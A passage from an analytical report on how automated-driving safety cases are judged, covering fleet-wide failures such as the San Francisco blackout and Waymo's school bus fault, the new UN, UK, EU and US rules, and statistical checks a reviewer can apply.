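Tracking the crash rate would not have revealed any of these problems. Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus fault. The Cruise crash would have counted as a single injury crash even if the car had stayed still, so the count does not reflect the car's separate decision to move, which dragged the woman 20 feet. The blocked streets would appear in the crash statistics only if vehicles collided.

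Averages can hide disruption even when a company measures it directly. Suppose 1,000 cars each operate for 12 hours a day, and one evening 50 of them block a street for two hours. That is 100 vehicle-hours of obstruction in a year with 4.4 million hours of service, or about 0.002%. The company could truthfully report that its cars keep moving more than 99.99% of the time, but that figure would not show that 50 cars blocked the same street at once, which could delay an ambulance.

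The developer therefore needs separate limits for blocked emergency crews, illegal passing of school buses and large obstructions, in keeping with the idea that safety requires more than limiting total risk. It should also measure these events by their size and location. Fifty cars that each stop for a minute in different parts of a city might annoy 50 drivers, but the same cars stopping together for a minute outside a fire station could delay a fire engine.

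### When one fault affects the whole fleet

The San Francisco blackout resembled the power cut that Koopman and Widen had warned about in 2024. If 1,000 cars each had a one in 1,000 chance of needing help in any given minute, independently of one another, the chance of more than ten needing it in the same minute would be about 1 in 100 million. A citywide blackout makes that almost certain. A safety case that multiplies the risk per car by the number of cars will get the average right but badly underestimate how many cars can need help at once.

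Vehicles with the same software can also repeat one another's mistakes when there is no power cut. Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the three Waymos that entered the construction closure on Route 101 all did so on 5 November 2026. An engineer would learn little about the next driver from a human who entered by mistake, but three cars with the same software making the same mistake suggest a fault that could affect the whole fleet.

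Such clusters also make an SPI less reliable. Suppose failures in the crossing example came in groups of three. An ADS at its limit would then reach seven failures in 30 days about 8% of the time instead of 3%, and an ADS at three times the limit would reach seven only 58% of the time instead of 79%. The developer should count a cluster as one event when estimating how often the triggering condition occurs, but count every car when estimating the harm.

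Some failures come from interactions between the cars. During the blackout, robotaxis blocked other robotaxis, and Stanford CIS, a centre for research on internet law and policy, pointed out that clearing the jam could require moving particular cars first. A remote assistant who handles each car separately, in the order requests arrive, might spend time on one that cannot move until another has left. The operator needs someone who can see the whole street and has the authority to direct the cars as a group.

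Shared software makes repairs faster. Waymo installed its school bus fix across the fleet in 12 days, which nobody could do with 3,000 human drivers. But the faulty prediction model had reached the cars in the same way. A developer that releases each update to part of the fleet first can compare the two versions' SPIs and keep the service running with the cars on the older version if the new one needs repair. This precaution does not help in a power cut that stops both versions, so the operator also needs spare assistants and a practised way of getting the cars off the road.

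## What approval authorities require

In the European Union and many countries outside it, a government authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it, so the safety case has to convince someone outside the company. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, written to work under both arrangements.

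CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that the forum voted twice on the same requirements. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement with 62 parties. Once one of these countries approves a vehicle, the manufacturer can sell it in the others without further checks. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada but has no mutual recognition of approvals.

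### What the UN rules ask for

The safety case is the central document. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January 2026 draft, explains that the manufacturer must set out claims, arguments and evidence that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must also describe the ODD, including the expected road types, weather, lighting and other traffic.

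The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures for managing safety from development to use on the road. Internal and external auditors must check this system periodically.

The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and the manufacturer must show that each source is credible. The authority can ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests. A June proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would require manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each set of simulation tools. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, objected that the draft's simulation rules cover the qualifications of individual staff but give no benchmark for how much validation is enough.

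Once the vehicles are in service, the manufacturer must monitor them and report "critical" and "significant" occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The Alliance considers the draft thresholds too low. They would include any injury that needs "medical attention", which might mean a bandage from a pharmacy, and crashes after which a car needs towing, perhaps only because of a damaged sensor. It prefers the thresholds NHTSA already uses. But low thresholds help an authority notice changes early, because minor events are much more frequent than serious ones. They work best if each report also records severity, so that minor events do not count as much as serious ones.

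Every vehicle must also carry a recorder that stores safety-related data in a standard format and protects it from manipulation. This reduces investigators' dependence on what a company chooses to show them, which was a problem after the Cruise crash in 2023.

Under the draft, the ADS must also obey traffic rules and "shall not cause" collisions. After a collision, it must stay where it is unless a road safety agent directs it to move. That requirement would have ruled out the manoeuvre in which the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. The Alliance points out that help may take a long time to arrive in some parts of the United States.

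### Acceptable risk without a number

The draft requires the remaining risk to be below an unreasonable level and the ADS to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Sidley notes that the draft contains no quantitative performance requirements. The Alliance objects that the draft does not define the human baseline or explain how to show that an ADS matches it.

The choice of baseline can determine the result. Suppose one manufacturer's model of a careful driver starts braking 0.75 seconds after a pedestrian steps out, and another's starts after 1.25 seconds. At 50 kilometres per hour, the second model travels about 7 metres further before braking. An ADS might therefore hit a pedestrian whom the first model would avoid, yet still perform as well as the second.

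A separate guidance document only partly addresses this problem. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, a proposed passage treats the careful driver as a general concept, and manufacturers should explain how they apply it. They may use a model driver, rules of good behaviour or a combination, and no approach is considered better in advance. If they use data on human drivers, they must select and interpret the data appropriately. A reviewer can therefore challenge the slower model, but has no official reaction time to compare it with.

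Sidley does not describe any duty to state a confidence level or an interval. The rules do create some indirect pressure to discuss uncertainty, for example by requiring credible simulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* also proposes that the performance problems manufacturers must report as unreasonable risks include those "beyond expected variability".

A manufacturer can apply that test only if it has predicted how much variation to expect. If it predicted four failures to give way per month across the fleet, nine in one month would be a clear warning, because nine or more would occur in only about 2% of months if the prediction were right. A manufacturer that promised only that failures would be "rare" could argue that nine was still rare. An authority that wants predictions with intervals should therefore ask for them before approval.

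### What the guidance adds, and what is still missing

The guidance is meant to help manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies apply the rules consistently (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). It covers what evidence to provide, how to structure a safety case and how to monitor vehicles in service. The forum is due to vote on it in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), so the first applications for approval may arrive before it is final.

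Some late changes made the guidance easier to apply but less demanding. One July proposal deleted the expectation that a manufacturer actively develops its staff's competence, and focused instead on whether it has training plans. Another cut the word "effective" from "effective communication channels". An auditor can quickly confirm that a training plan or reporting channel exists, but needs much longer to find out whether an engineer who reports a problem can delay a launch, which is what matters for safety culture.

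The drafters have until January 2029 to propose amendments, and their next phase begins in The Hague on 7 December 2026. GlobalAutoRegs lists a European Commission proposal for an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures. Britain has suggested considering requirements for what an ADS does when expected remote support is unavailable. Both would have been relevant to the robotaxis that blocked San Francisco's streets during the 2025 power cut.

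Japan wants the group to examine end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan is concerned that it is hard to see how such a model reaches a decision, reproduce its behaviour or find the cause of a crash. The existing rules are meant to be technology-neutral, so a manufacturer can already submit an end-to-end system. But a safety case that argues separately about detection, prediction and planning may not fit a system without those parts, and the authority will have to decide what can replace that argument.

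### Self-certification in the United States

US manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which NHTSA writes and enforces. According to *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026), these standards do not explicitly address fully driverless systems, and states control testing, deployment, insurance and enforcement. A company may therefore need a safety case to operate a car in California but not to certify it federally.

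The new global regulation does not change this automatically. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country in the 1998 agreement is expected to begin its own process for adopting some or all of the text. A country that cannot do so gives the reason in writing. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations.

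One obstacle is that US law requires safety standards to be objective, so that a manufacturer can determine for itself whether a vehicle complies. A requirement to "drive like a competent and careful person" is hard to turn into such a standard. The Alliance supported adopting the global regulation but asked NHTSA to keep documentation and reporting duties out of the safety standards and to consider putting them in ordinary regulations instead.

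NHTSA's work on the standards has so far mostly concerned hardware. It has studied how 81 of them apply to unusual vehicle designs (NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment*). In September 2025 it announced plans to adapt the standards for gear selection, windscreen clearing and lights to vehicles without manual controls. These changes make it easier to build a car with no driver's seat, but they do not set how safely its ADS must drive.

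Until the standards change, a manufacturer whose design does not comply needs an exemption. Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals. In August 2025 NHTSA exempted it for demonstrations on public roads and closed an investigation into whether Zoox had been entitled to self-certify the vehicle. Commercial service requires a different exemption, which federal law has limited to 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer. Tesla's Cybercab, which also has no steering wheel or pedals, was the subject of an audit in September 2026. An audit can show that a self-certified car breaks a federal standard, but no federal standard yet tests how an ADS drives.

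NHTSA is also preparing its first guidance on automated driving since 2017 (NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*). It may include chapters on safety cases, safety management, remote assistance and work zones, but it will be voluntary. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority and replace state rules with a clearer federal framework.

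Approval before sale lets an independent authority reject a weak safety case before the public is exposed to the vehicle. It would not necessarily have prevented Waymo's school bus violations, because the software release that contributed to them went to cars already in service. An authority would have had to review that update or detect the violations afterwards. When software changes monthly, both systems depend heavily on monitoring after release.

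### How the UK and EU rules compare

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles with two aims. The first is that authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a higher standard than matching the average driver. The second is that their use should make roads in Great Britain safer overall.

The Act follows proposals from the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission. A company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how the vehicle drives, and a licensed operator is responsible for journeys with nobody on board who could take over. Both must provide safety information after authorisation, and withholding it or giving false information can be a crime. Government inspectors can investigate incidents to learn from them without assigning blame, and ministers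 must monitor and report on how the vehicles perform.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), as adopted, treats a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable transport services and situations. The comparison for an automated shuttle could therefore be a city bus, as under GAMAB. The regulation also gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, but lets the manufacturer justify another measure.

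Of these rules, the EU's come closest to setting a numerical limit, but no manufacturer could show before its first approval that it was within that limit. Recital 5 of the European Commission's regulation therefore supplements tests with documentation showing that the ADS is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios and throughout its life. Manufacturers must also have a safety management system and report on the vehicles in use.

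Few of these rules are fully in effect. The table shows their status in early December 2026, including that of a Chinese standard partly based on the draft global regulation.

| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Due to take effect around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object |
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Adopted in June 2026; binding only where a country puts it into national law |
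| UN guidance document | Vote expected in March 2027 |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force; amended in March 2026 |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Law since May 2024; the government's target for full implementation is the second half of 2027 |
| US federal rules | No standard for how an ADS drives; comments on the new guidance are open until 31 July 2027 |
| China's GB 44721:2026 | Applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028 |

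UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the UN rules would take effect in about a month. But the legal notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives countries six months to object to Regulation No. 185. If there are still 62 parties, blocking it would take 13 objections, which is unlikely after a unanimous vote. The EU's latest changes are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), and the Chinese dates come from GlobalAutoRegs.

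### Can authorities judge a safety case?

A complete safety case may be too large for an authority to check. HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023) therefore proposed that manufacturers and operators submit summary reports. Summaries save time but let the company decide what to leave out.

An authority could instead ask for access to the full case and check a sample. In the earlier example of a case with 6,000 recorded doubts, a full review would take 3,000 hours, but checking 100 doubts at random would take 50. If the company had answered 5% of its doubts badly, the reviewer would almost certainly find at least one bad answer. If it had answered only six badly, she would have about a 10% chance of finding one, and any of the six might conceal a deadly fault. She should therefore choose some doubts at random, to test the general quality of the work, and others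 where a wrong answer could kill somebody.

Checking the answers still takes expertise in machine learning, statistics and vehicle engineering. The Alliance doubts that third parties have the capacity to assess an ADS in all the complex situations it may meet, and argues that reviews of a company's processes depend on the reviewer's judgement. The Alliance's members have an interest in lighter oversight, but regulators have raised related questions. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Switzerland asked whether a provision on authorities' competence also applied to countries that receive an approval granted elsewhere. Britain answered that it applied only to the authority granting the approval.

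That answer is reasonable, since a receiving country does not assess the vehicle. Each country therefore depends on the expertise of the others, because a vehicle approved on a weak case by one authority can enter many markets. A British paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs also found that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no specific provision for assessing them. Authorities will share their experience in workshops until November 2028. Until they have more experience, they would do well to hire outside specialists for the parts they cannot judge and to publish the specialists' names.

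### Would fixed tests be more objective?

The UN rules rely less on pass/fail tests than most vehicle regulations do. The Alliance would prefer measurable, scenario-based criteria, so that two assessors would reach the same result. Fixed tests would also be cheaper for a small authority to run, and a company that failed one could not win approval by argument.

A developer can train its ADS for a published test. Suppose an ADS fails one in ten unfamiliar scenarios but has been trained on all 200 in an official catalogue. It will pass the catalogue, but the result will show the authority little about how it behaves elsewhere. If the authority keeps another 50 scenarios secret, this ADS has only a 0.5% chance of passing them all. But an ADS that fails one in 1,000 would pass all 50 about 95% of the time, so secret tests catch poor systems but cannot show that serious failures are rare.

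Measurements from ordinary driving could also make assessments more objective. European Commission researchers tested how well simple measures distinguish crashes from normal driving, using records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a large study of human drivers. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead would identify the crash about 88% of the time. That is accurate enough to help choose which recordings to review, but not to approve or reject a vehicle. An ADS may also crash in different ways from a person.

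Fixed tests are therefore most useful as a minimum. An ADS that hits a pedestrian in a simple test should fail, whatever its safety case contains, and one that passes still needs an argument about untested situations. China seems to be moving towards combining fixed tests with a safety case. Its representative told the UN group that the national rules would build on the global draft with more detailed provisions.

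### How much should be public?

The Alliance warns that the UN rules could expose confidential business information and personal data. Some secrecy is justified, because publishing software or detailed descriptions of weaknesses could help competitors or attackers, and recordings can identify passengers and pedestrians. Engineers might also stop writing down doubts if they expected them to be quoted in court, which would make the safety case worse.

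These reasons apply more to some parts of a case than to others. A competitor gains little from learning that a company allows one failure to give way per 100,000 crossings, while residents could use that figure to hold the company to its promise. It would be reasonable for the authority to see everything and for the public to see the main claims, the ODD, the human benchmark, the monitoring thresholds and any breaches. Companies could also share a newly discovered hazard without revealing how their software handles it. In September 2026, the UN group set up a task force on exchanging information about scenarios.

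### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can learn a good deal about how a safety case treats uncertainty by asking the following six questions. The order matters because a figure for the wrong vehicle or benchmark is not worth analysing further.

| Question | Signs of a weak answer |
|---|---|
| Which software version, vehicle and ODD does each result cover? | The company adds up miles from different versions or cities without arguing that they are comparable |
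| How much harm is acceptable, and compared with which driver? | The company chose the benchmark after seeing its results, or uses the average driver where the law requires a careful one |
| How uncertain is each essential figure? | A single percentage, or an interval that allows only for chance |
| Which doubts remain, and what did the team change because of the others? | The team refuted every doubt and changed nothing |
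| What observation would show that a claim is false, and how long would it take to appear? | The company monitors only crashes, or cannot say how soon it would notice a problem |
| Who must act on that observation, and what will they do? | A promise to investigate, with no condition for stopping |

Suppose a company reports that its ADS has driven 4 million miles without a serious-injury crash and is therefore safer than a careful human driver. In answer to the first question, the company says only 1 million of those miles were driven with the current software. In answer to the second, it gives a benchmark of 0.21 such crashes per million miles, the average for all drivers.

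Answering the third question shows how little the record proves. The 95% upper bound on the crash rate is 0.75 per million miles if all the miles count, and 3 if only the current version's miles do. Both are far above the benchmark, and a careful driver's rate would be even lower than the benchmark. The company has recorded one remaining doubt, about cyclists at night, and gives good evidence that it changed the sensors in response to two others.

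The company monitors only injuries, and it wants to deploy 100 cars that would each drive 4,000 miles a month. If the cars had serious-injury crashes at three times the benchmark rate, the fleet would have one about every four months, so the company might operate dangerous cars for months before noticing. It also has no stopping condition. The reviewer should reject the claim that the ADS is safer than a careful driver, but she need not reject a pilot. If the authority can limit the fleet, as California's can, she could recommend 20 cars and no night driving, provided the company first adds near-miss monitoring and agrees in writing to conditions for stopping.
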